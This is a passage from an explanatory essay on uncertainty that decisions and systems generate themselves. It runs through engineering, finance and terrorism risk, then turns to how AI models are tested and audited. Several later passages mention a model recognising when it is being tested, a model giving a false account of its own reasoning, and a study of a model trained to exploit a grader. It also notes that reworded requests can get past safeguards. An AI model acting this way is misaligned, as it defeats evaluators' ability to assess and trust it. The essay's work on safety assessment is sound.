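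In decision theory, one option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Choosing the dominant option makes sense if the choice doesn't affect which state occurs, but safeguards are meant to make an accident less likely. If they cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%, the expected loss falls from 50 (5% of 1,000) to 20 (1% of 1,000, plus 10 for the safeguards). With these figures, safeguards are worth buying whenever they reduce the chance of an accident by more than one percentage point.

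The repair is to choose states that don't depend on the act. If the only thing that can wreck the machine is an earthquake, the planner can use the strength of the earthquake. Say there is a 1% chance of a violent earthquake, which would wreck the machine in any case, and a 4% chance of a moderate one, which would wreck it only if it had no safeguards:

| | Violent earthquake (1%) | Moderate earthquake (4%) | Neither (95%) | Expected loss |
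|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 1,010 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Without safeguards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

Going without safeguards is still 10 cheaper in two of the columns, but it is 990 more expensive after a moderate earthquake. Neither option dominates, so the planner has to consider the probabilities.

This is easy with earthquakes because safeguards can't influence them. When the danger comes from the machine itself, there may be no outside event to use. The planner can still define the states by what would happen under each choice: an accident either way, an accident only without safeguards, an accident only with them, or no accident. The choice can't affect which state is true, because each state already covers both choices. Nobody can check which state is true, because the machine runs either with safeguards or without them. But the expected losses depend only on the overall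 accident probabilities of 5% and 1%. Even if the safeguards caused half of the remaining accidents, the expected losses would still be 50 and 20.

Mathematicians sometimes use a different repair, called a change of measure, which keeps the probabilities fixed and adjusts the costs to compensate. In the example, the planner could use a 5% chance of an accident for both options. With safeguards, the actual chance is 1%, a fifth of that, so the planner counts a fifth of the accident's cost, which is 202 instead of 1,010. The actual chance of no accident is 99% rather than 95%, so the cost of that outcome rises from 10 to about 10.4. The expected loss with safeguards is again 20.

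So this kind of dependence doesn't require a new theory of probability, but it does cause practical difficulties. Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues note that a change of measure usually destroys the mathematical properties that make large problems solvable. They study how a manufacturer should decide which factories make which products. A factory that makes many products can respond better to changes in demand, but it loses time switching between them. Making a product abroad can also reduce demand for it, for instance because of tariffs.

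A standard algorithm for such problems uses its results for one plan to calculate a limit on how good any other plan could be. If the probabilities depend on the plan, that limit applies only to plans with the same probabilities, and the number of different sets of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of factories and products. In an illustrative example, Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues found that accounting for the plan's effect on the probabilities gave a modest improvement of up to 3.2%. They also found that the best design could be more or less flexible than the one a standard analysis would choose, so a planner who ignored this effect would not know whether to add or remove flexibility.

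### Hazards that people already guard against

People exposed to a hazard also make decisions about it. Shogren and Crocker (1992) call a risk endogenous when individuals can influence the hazards they face. In *Endogenous Risk and Environmental Policy*, they argue that environmental policy has wrongly assumed that individuals can't.

If most families in a town with polluted wells boil their water, the number of illnesses reflects both the pollution and the boiling. An official who counts few illnesses may wrongly decide that the pollution is fairly harmless. Shogren and Crocker therefore reject the usual division of labour, in which scientists assess a risk and officials then decide how to manage it. They want a single model that covers both the physical hazard and how people respond to it.

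They also argue that a cost-benefit analysis undervalues risk reduction if it leaves out what people do to protect themselves. Cleaning up the wells would save these families the fuel and trouble of boiling their water, even if it prevented few illnesses.

Protection can also move a risk to someone else. A farmer who builds a bank along a river may keep his own fields dry by sending the flood onto his neighbour's. If officials add up the protection each farmer has gained, they will overestimate how much safer the valley is.

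### Learning by building or by waiting

A decision can affect when people discover a fact without changing the fact. Goel and Grossmann (2005), in *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs*, mention a gas company that learns a field's properties only after it installs a well platform there. The company's plans don't change the amount of gas underground, but the company has to spend money to find out how much there is.

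Whether to delay a risky project until more is known depends partly on whether waiting will provide the information. Epstein (1980) analysed decisions in which information arrives automatically as time passes, but some information comes only from acting. A gas company that waits ten years without drilling may learn a lot about the price of gas but nothing about the field.

The economist Robert Pindyck built a theory of investment around this difference in *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year. He separates two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the project will need, and a company resolves it only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty is about things outside the project, such as wages, the price of steel or new regulations, which change whether or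 not the company is building. He applied the theory to American nuclear power plants of the 1980s, which faced both kinds.

Technical uncertainty is a reason to start a project, because early work reveals what the rest will cost and waiting reveals nothing. But uncertainty about input costs is a reason to wait. In one of Pindyck's examples, a project with a payoff of $3.2 would cost $3 today, but next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal chance. Building now would earn a profit of $0.2, while waiting would earn $0.6 on average, because the company would build only if the cost fell, and would then earn $1.2.

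A slightly larger example shows how the danger of an accident changes the argument. A company is considering a project that will be worth 100 when finished. The first phase costs 30. The rest is equally likely to cost 20 or 140, and the company will learn which only after completing the first phase. The average total cost is 110, so the project seems to lose 10.

But the company can stop after the first phase. If the rest costs 20, it will finish the project and gain 80. If the rest costs 140, it will give up, because the finished project is worth only 100. Starting is therefore worth half of 80, minus the 30 spent on the first phase, which is 10.

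Now suppose the company could learn the total cost by waiting, and that waiting is free. Half the time it would find that the cost is 50, start, and make a profit of 50. The other half of the time it would never start. Waiting is therefore worth 25 on average, which is better than starting at once.

Finally, suppose that building is the only way to learn, and that the first phase also has a probability p of causing a loss of 1,000. Starting is now worth 10 − 1,000p, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 1%.

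Pindyck's case for starting early assumes that the company can abandon the project and lose only the money it has spent. But abandoning the project can't undo an accident that has already happened. It is also hard to be sure that a risk is below 1%, because even if each such first phase carried a 1% risk, companies would have a 1 in 10 chance of completing about 230 of them without an accident.

A company may be able to learn more safely. Pindyck notes that for some projects it can pay for an engineering study before deciding whether to build. In the example, a study that revealed the remaining cost would be worth up to 15 if there were no danger, since it would raise the value of the project from 10 to 25. If the first phase had a 1% chance of causing the loss of 1,000, the study would be worth up to 20. With the study, the company would run that risk only half as often, because it would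 never begin a project that it was going to abandon.

### Reactions that feed on themselves

In these examples, one planner makes a decision and the world responds in a fixed way. The odds are harder to work out when many people react to one another.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin use the term "endogenous risk" differently from Shogren and Crocker. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) defines it as the risk from shocks that are generated and amplified within a system. The paper is mainly about financial markets, but it opens with the example of a footbridge.

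The Millennium Bridge over the Thames in London opened on 10 June 2000. Thousands of people walked onto it, and within moments it was swaying so violently that some clung to the rails. The bridge closed for more than 18 months. Engineers tested it with shaking machines and found that the problem was sideways vibration at one cycle per second. The bridge was easily strong enough to carry the crowd's weight.

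People take about two steps per second, pushing slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so each person's sideways push repeats about once per second. The sideways force is only about 25 newtons, a tenth of the vertical force, and in a crowd walking at random the pushes to the left and right should roughly cancel out. If 156 people were each equally likely to be on their left or right foot, independently of everyone else, the chance of all being on the same foot at a given moment would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁶.

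The tiny figure would be correct if the steps were independent, but they were not, which makes it worthless here. In Danielsson and Shin's account, a gust of wind moves the bridge a little and everyone on it adjusts their balance at the same time. This pushes the bridge further, so they adjust again, more strongly, and the wobble keeps growing after the gust has passed. Danielsson and Shin conclude that with enough people on the bridge, the probability that they will end up walking in step is close to one.

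Later tests by Arup, the engineering firm, found that the wobble began at 156 walkers. Below that number, extra people made little difference, but at 166 the movement increased sharply. A trial with 100 people would have made the bridge look safe, even if it had been repeated a thousand times.

A simple model of a falling market shows why feedback can have a sudden effect. Suppose a fall of 1 in the price leads to sales that push it down by a further k, and each further fall leads to more sales in the same proportion. The total fall is then 1 + k + k² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. When k is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original fall, and when k is 0.9, it multiplies it by 10. Once k reaches 1, the price keeps falling until something else stops it. A small increase in how strongly people react can therefore turn a disturbance that would have died away into one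 that keeps growing.

Danielsson and Shin think something like this happened in the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds were using "portfolio insurance", a trading rule meant to limit their losses, which required them to sell shares when prices fell and buy when prices rose. One small fund following such a rule does little harm. By 1987, funds worth around $100 billion, about 3% of the market, followed formal programmes of this kind. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. Under their rules, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares, but they managed to sell only about $4 billion. When trading opened on Monday 19 October, many sellers were waiting, and much of the market stopped functioning.

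Danielsson and Shin compare the usual approach to financial risk with roulette. A gambler can work out the odds on an unfamiliar roulette wheel by watching enough spins, because nobody's bets affect where the ball lands. They think a market in crisis is more like poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. Past results are a poor guide if the players have changed their strategies.

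Safety rules can be part of the feedback. British regulators required life insurers to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the regulators suspended this test for several weeks. Insurers that failed it might have had to sell shares, and if many had sold at once, they would have helped cause the fall they were preparing for.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, modelled this idea mathematically. The firms in their model seek only to maximise profit, but a rule limits how much they can risk losing relative to their capital. While they have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and prices move less than the news alone would move them. When losses reduce their capital, they all have to sell at the same time, and price swings become much larger. Anyone who treats risk in such a market as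 external will probably underestimate it in calm times and overestimate it in a crisis. The model also shows how firms that each behave prudently can together make the crisis worse for all of them.

Danielsson and Shin go further and claim that endogenous risk does the greatest damage in financial markets. As evidence, their 2002 paper gives three crises that they rank as the most dramatic in recent memory. These cases show that feedback can be very destructive, but not how often it is the main cause. Danielsson and Shin also accept that treating uncertainty as external does little harm when markets are working normally.

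Engineers understood the bridge much better after testing it with a crowd. Pedestrians react in much the same way each time, so the engineers could measure the reaction and include it in their calculations. Traders may change their strategies after a crash, which makes their next reaction harder to predict. Reactions are even harder to predict when people are trying to make the safety measures fail.

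### Attackers who adapt

Probabilistic risk analysis is a set of methods for breaking a possible disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each. Engineers used it for nuclear reactors, and after the attacks of 2001 the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism. A common version of the formula is:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism. It recommended models in which terrorists observe American defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. Such models would calculate the probability of an attack instead of taking it from experts' estimates.

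Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the older approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They agreed that terrorists adapt, but argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows. Experts can estimate the chance of an attack given today's defences, and revise the estimate when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating the chance of a natural disaster.

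They also argued that intelligence agencies will make such judgements anyway, and that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. The State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against.

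In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that terrorism differs fundamentally from earthquakes because terrorists can do research before they attack. Terrorists may read a published assessment and avoid the targets it ranks highest, but Brown and Cox's main example applies even if the assessment stays secret.

In the example, a terrorist group can attack city A or city B, but not both. As far as anyone knows, an attack on A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would reduce the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would reduce the deaths in either to 200,000.

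Protecting both cities lightly can save more lives than protecting B alone, even though B seems the obvious target and protecting it looks best in a simple analysis. Suppose the attackers can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that they will learn it would, and attack B. Otherwise they will switch to A, where they have a 30% chance of success. Protecting B alone would then save 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both cities lightly would save 576,000.

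If the attackers can't do this research, protecting B is better after all. The expected number of deaths in each case is:

| Defence | Attackers cannot research B | Attackers can research B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence therefore depends on what the attackers could learn, which doesn't appear in the standard formula.

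Brown and Cox add that better-informed attackers could be less of a threat. If the group could research both cities, which they describe as the lowest-risk case, there is a 28% chance it would find that neither attack would work and call off the plan. But on their own figures, this reduces only the number of attempts. The chance of a successful attack is 72% whether the group can research both cities or only B, and 60% if it can research neither.

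Data on past attacks can also mislead, as another of their invented examples shows:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed roughly twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have usually chosen it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed and will strengthen the defences against them. If the new defences lead the elite attackers to switch to type B, their success rate will nearly double.

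This problem could arise with anything that responds to the conditions of the assessment, including an AI model that recognises when it is being tested. It doesn't affect a record of lift failures, because being assessed doesn't change when a lift fails.

Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have. They added that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

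They were also sceptical about statistical forecasts of conflict. One American forecasting programme aimed for 80% accuracy, and its evaluators found that naive models could come close to this largely by predicting no change. A model that always predicts no change misses the start and end of every conflict.

Brown and Cox are right that the standard formula can recommend the wrong defence. Their example is a weaker argument against using probability in general, because they used ordinary probabilities to calculate that splitting the defences would save 576,000 lives. They included the attackers' research in that calculation, and they accept that analysts can often do so. The National Academies treat attackers' goals and capabilities as epistemic uncertainty, which intelligence work can refine. On that view, a defender who doesn't know whether the attackers can research city B can also assign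 a probability to that. With the figures in the table, protecting both cities is better if that probability is above 62.5%, and protecting B alone is better if it is lower.

Ezell and colleagues' advice to reassess the probabilities when the defences change is also hard to apply because, as they admit, it is "next to impossible" to determine whether terrorists know about a particular defence and are adjusting to it. When the defender has no good basis for a probability, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the example, that means protecting both cities lightly, which limits the worst-case expected deaths to 144,000 instead of 180,000 but results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the attackers turn out to be unable to do the research.

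## Opacity in things people have built

A machine can surprise its makers even if nobody attacks it and no crowd reacts to it. A part may wear out, or the design may be wrong even though every part works as intended. Safety engineers have long treated these as separate problems. Software made design errors urgent because software doesn't wear out. Much of what safety engineers learned about testing programs also applies to AI models.

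### Worn parts and wrong designs

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a pipeline valve when the pressure gets too high. It distinguishes random hardware failures, which happen at unpredictable times because a part has degraded, from systematic failures, which have a fixed cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the software. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which people can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like.

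A worn seal causes a random failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* lists a valve fitted the wrong way round as a systematic failure. Such a fault can go unnoticed for years, but it causes a failure every time its trigger occurs. Once properly corrected, it should never come back, whereas a new seal starts to wear out at once.

A spare part helps only against random hardware failures. If a valve sticks once in every 100 attempts to close it, two valves in series will both stick about once in 10,000 attempts, provided they fail independently. But if the designer chose a valve that always jams below freezing, both will jam on the same cold night. Lundteigen and Rausand add that manufacturers' published failure rates mainly cover random hardware failures, and that operators often see higher rates in practice.

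The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other broke. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed became too large for the software to convert. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. This is sensible if a component has broken and a working spare is available. Neither unit had broken, but because both ran the same code on the same flight, they shut down about 0.05 seconds apart. The Board blamed a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures".

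The same software had worked well on Ariane 4, but that rocket flew a different trajectory. The routine that failed had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, and the Board presumed that engineers had kept it because they were reluctant to change something that worked.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Copies of a program share its mistakes, so several teams could each write their own version and use the answer that most versions give. Engineers call this N-version programming. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion.

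The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had strong reasons to trust.

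Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its results. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting 180. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. The student with the most experience of this sort of programming made several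 of the same mistakes as the others.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe this effect in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, both programs will fail on 1 in a million. Now suppose only 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program still fails on 1 in 1,000 overall, but both fail on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many as before.

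Knight and Leveson limited their claims because they had used only one problem, and none of the programs was much longer than 1,000 lines. They thought extra versions might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicted. Other researchers' experiments have also found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Copies of a single AI model are worse off than the 27 programs because they have the same weights and therefore all the same faults. A developer might still ask three copies and take the majority answer, because models usually generate answers partly at random. Voting prevents most random failures but makes systematic ones slightly more likely. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, voting lowers the chance to about 3 in a million. If the chance is 90%, voting raises it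 to 97%.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, because language models have made them cheap to write. Programs written by one model are unlikely to be more independent than programs written by 27 students.

### How much testing would be enough

A program can have a probability of failure even though it either contains a given mistake or doesn't. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that its inputs arrive unpredictably. From the outside, a program that fails on rare inputs looks much like a part that breaks at random. The same mathematics describes both, so systematic failure doesn't need a separate theory in this respect.

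The difficulty is the amount of evidence needed. Civil aviation commonly requires that a critical system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this as reasonable because, if a system just met the requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

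The survival formula used earlier for human extinction also gives the length of test required. To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers must run it without failure until a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of lasting so long, which takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours. That is roughly 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for ten thousand machines running at once. Butler and Finelli note that the systems they have in mind usually cost too much to test more than ten of them.

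Littlewood and Strigini put the limit more intuitively. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further 10,000 is only 1 in 11. To be confident of a million hours after a test of 1,000, the tester must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

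Fixing faults as they appear during the test doesn't solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain cause failures more and more rarely. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs to estimate how long it would take to reach the standard required of aircraft. In the quickest case, the last fault alone would take 45,000 years to appear. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply add the hours run after a repair to those run before it.

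Bridge builders don't need 340,000 years of testing, because a beam that holds twice the heaviest load it will ever carry will also hold lighter ones. Programmers can't use this argument because software has no obvious equivalent of load. Littlewood and Strigini write that software fails because of particular combinations of events, rather than too much of some identifiable stress. A safety margin, the usual protection against earthquakes, is therefore hard even to define for software.

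AI models seem to have this problem too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a milder wording of it.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than test results, such as a development team's record. If a team's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone with no other information should still give the eleventh attempt a 1 in 12 chance of failing. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification fits the conditions in which the program will run. The specification for Ariane 5's guidance units, for example, left out the rocket's own trajectory. A chatbot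 usually has no complete specification to prove anything against, since nobody has written down exactly which answers are harmless.

### Who can't see what

The programmers' mistakes were hidden only until someone looked in the right place. Knight and Leveson found and corrected all 45 faults. One caused 1,297 failures in the million tests because a programmer had typed "i" instead of "j". Anyone who reads Pascal can see what is wrong with that line and why the correction works.

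The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of this kind of opacity in 2009. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about the process that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if someone of that nature could never know all of this. Opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so the same program can be opaque to a passenger and transparent to the engineer who wrote it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds the condition that the person responsible must be able to survey the steps in time to use what they learn.

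Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates opacity caused by deliberate company or state secrecy, by lack of technical skill, and by the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Opening the files would address the first cause and a regulator could hire experts to address the second, but neither would do much about the third. A person who read one weight per second without a break would need more than 3,000 years to get through a model with 100 billion weights, and would still not understand it.

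This opacity might reflect a limit on human patience rather than on knowledge. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because they are too large to inspect, from those that are opaque in principle. It puts virtually all models trained on large datasets in both groups, because people may not even know which parts of the program came from them and which came from the training data.

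This explains how the opacity arises, but it doesn't show that nobody could overcome it. Biologists have learned a lot about organs that no one designed. One of Wood and Rebera's examples of opacity in principle is a system that depends on mathematics nobody knows yet, which suggests that the obstacle may be temporary. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity doesn't come from any limitation of the person studying the system. If trained networks have this kind of opacity, greater skill would not remove it, but a network's size alone is not evidence that they do.

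### An uncomputed digit of π

Nobody knows the digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place of π. The definition of π completely determines it, so the uncertainty comes only from not having done the calculation, not from chance or a lack of observations. Someone betting on whether the digit is a 7 would sensibly give it a probability of 1 in 10. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

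The usual rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so they leave no room for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. The statistician Leonard Savage admitted in 1967 that his own theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking relaxed the rules so that people's probabilities have to respect only the logical connections they know about. Odds of 1 in 10 are then rational until the gambler does the calculation. Doing it counts as learning something, just as looking at a die does.

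Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gave a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market where a ticket pays 1 if its statement turns out to be true, and an algorithm that revises the ticket prices every day. The prices are good if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. For example, if no efficient strategy can predict the digits of π, the algorithm's price for "this digit is a 7" settles at about 0.1. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but its existence is a reason to think that probability can apply to at least some logical uncertainty.

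A finished AI model is in some ways like π. If its users turn off the random choice of words, the weights and the request determine each answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The answer doesn't depend on anything hidden, such as a buried geological fault, or on future events. Developers are in a better position than the gambler, because they can find out the answer to a single request by running the model.

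People assessing a language model's risks want to know how it would respond to every possible request. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests that are only 20 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Whether any of them would produce a working recipe for a nerve agent is already settled, but for practical purposes it is as unknown as a digit of π that no one has calculated.

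Models differ from the digits of π in one way that makes them easier to predict and another that makes them harder. The digits of π show no known pattern, so knowing the nearby digits doesn't help the gambler guess one. Models usually respond to similar requests in similar ways, so tests are informative, though rewording a request can change the response. But everybody agrees on odds of 1 in 10 for the digit, and there is no agreed figure for how a model will respond to a request unlike any that developers have tested. There is also ordinary uncertainty about which requests people will send, which no calculation on the weights can resolve.

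Dam engineers face logical uncertainty too, because they may have the right equations for the stress in a wall but not yet have solved them. They can estimate the stress without building the wall, using approximate methods whose errors they can also estimate. For AI, it matters whether there is a comparable short cut from a model's weights to its behaviour. There may not be one for every question, if John von Neumann was right to conjecture that some machines have no description simpler than themselves.

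### What interpretability could explain by 2026

Interpretability researchers are looking for such short cuts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is much less capable than the frontier models of 2026, produced particular answers. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable imitation, whose components often correspond to recognisable ideas, and followed the links between these components.

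To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found components for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with the components for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about the model, because the researchers predicted what the change would do before making it.

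Researchers studied how a language model added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when a user asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. That account was false, so asking a model how it reached an answer is no substitute for examining its components.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, and even in the successful cases the traces captured only some of what was happening. A result like this can explain an answer someone has already seen, but it can't show that no request would produce a different kind of answer.

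*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise closer to a safety inspection. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from an automated grader, including by exploiting the grader's known errors, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. Access to the inside of a model therefore seems to help, although the successful teams also searched the training data, tested the model's behaviour, and knew they were auditing a model that might have a hidden problem.

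Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts, did worse than a simpler statistical method at detecting harmful requests. Touzet and colleagues judged the field's results too limited to remove much of the uncertainty about how models behave.

The 2026 work by Angell and colleagues shows how much better researchers can be at controlling a model than at explaining it. They calculated the difference between a model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it was running made harmful answers more likely. Researchers could therefore raise or lower how often a model refuses, but they still had to generate hundreds of answers to learn how often the unaltered model would fail to refuse.

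### What copying makes possible

In one respect, AI models are among the easiest objects in the world to study, because anyone with a model's weights can restore it to exactly the same state, change one thing and compare the results. Geologists can't rerun the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 with half the stress on the fault, or make 10,000 copies of a volcano and heat some of them. They have to wait for earthquakes and eruptions to happen and then work out which of many differences mattered.

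Sampling a model's answers repeatedly can reveal failures that a single answer doesn't show. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small models with public weights 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email about bank details. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only the single answer made up of its most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Repeated sampling could also change how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on the single answers, but it failed on more requests after 10,000 tries.

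Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered the models. Their method, importance sampling, estimates how often a rare event happens by studying a version of the system in which it is common. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x), and the altered model gives it with probability q(x), then each harmful answer x from the altered model is weighted by p(x)/q(x).

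Suppose 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Researchers can calculate an answer's probability under each model, p(x) and q(x), because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to get matching results, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

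The estimate is reliable only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original might give. If the alteration makes insults common but leaves a subtler kind of harm as rare as before, a sample of 500 will probably contain no examples of it. The researchers also need a reliable way to recognise harm, and they used another model to judge the answers.

Developers can also extrapolate from a small set of requests to a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a particular harmful output, even if it had not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added requests, so they extended the trend to larger numbers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest misuse risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten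 of the true value 86% of the time. Hydrologists use the same sort of regularity to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests. They acknowledge that real use may differ, and their simulated attackers didn't learn from failure as real ones do. A trend in a model's behaviour also provides little evidence about conditions that change that behaviour, for example if the model recognises a test.

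Copying also weakens the limit that Butler and Finelli described. With enough funding for computers, a million copies could complete 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing in about four months. Evidence can accumulate even faster when counted in requests instead of hours, because people send language models billions of requests a day and a popular model could handle 3 billion within days. If none led to a certain kind of disaster, that would be good evidence that such disasters happen less than once in a billion similar requests.

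But someone would have to notice if one of those requests had gone wrong, and by then the model would have been tested on the public. A failure rate of one in a billion can still mean several failures a day. The million copies also have to receive different requests, because sending them all the same one would yield little more than a precise estimate of the failure rate for that request. After the developer updates the model, it is uncertain how much of the old evidence still applies.

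Copying a model also creates a risthat a fleet of lifts doesn't have. Lifts wear out at different times, so after an accident in one, the others can keep running while engineers look for the cause. But a flaw in a model is in every copy from the start, so an attacker who finds a request that gets past the safeguards can send it to ten thousand copies on the same afternoon.

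## Is self-generated uncertainty a different kind of uncertainty?

AI models are hard to assess because they have so many possible inputs and every copy shares the same faults, but ordinary probability can represent both problems. Some philosophers think that certain technologies create uncertainty that probability can't represent. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) make an ambitious case for this view in *Living with Uncertainty*. They focus on nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, and especially on the hope of combining it with biology and computing to make systems that organise themselves. They admit that most nanotechnology at the time consisted instead of new materials that might be toxic.

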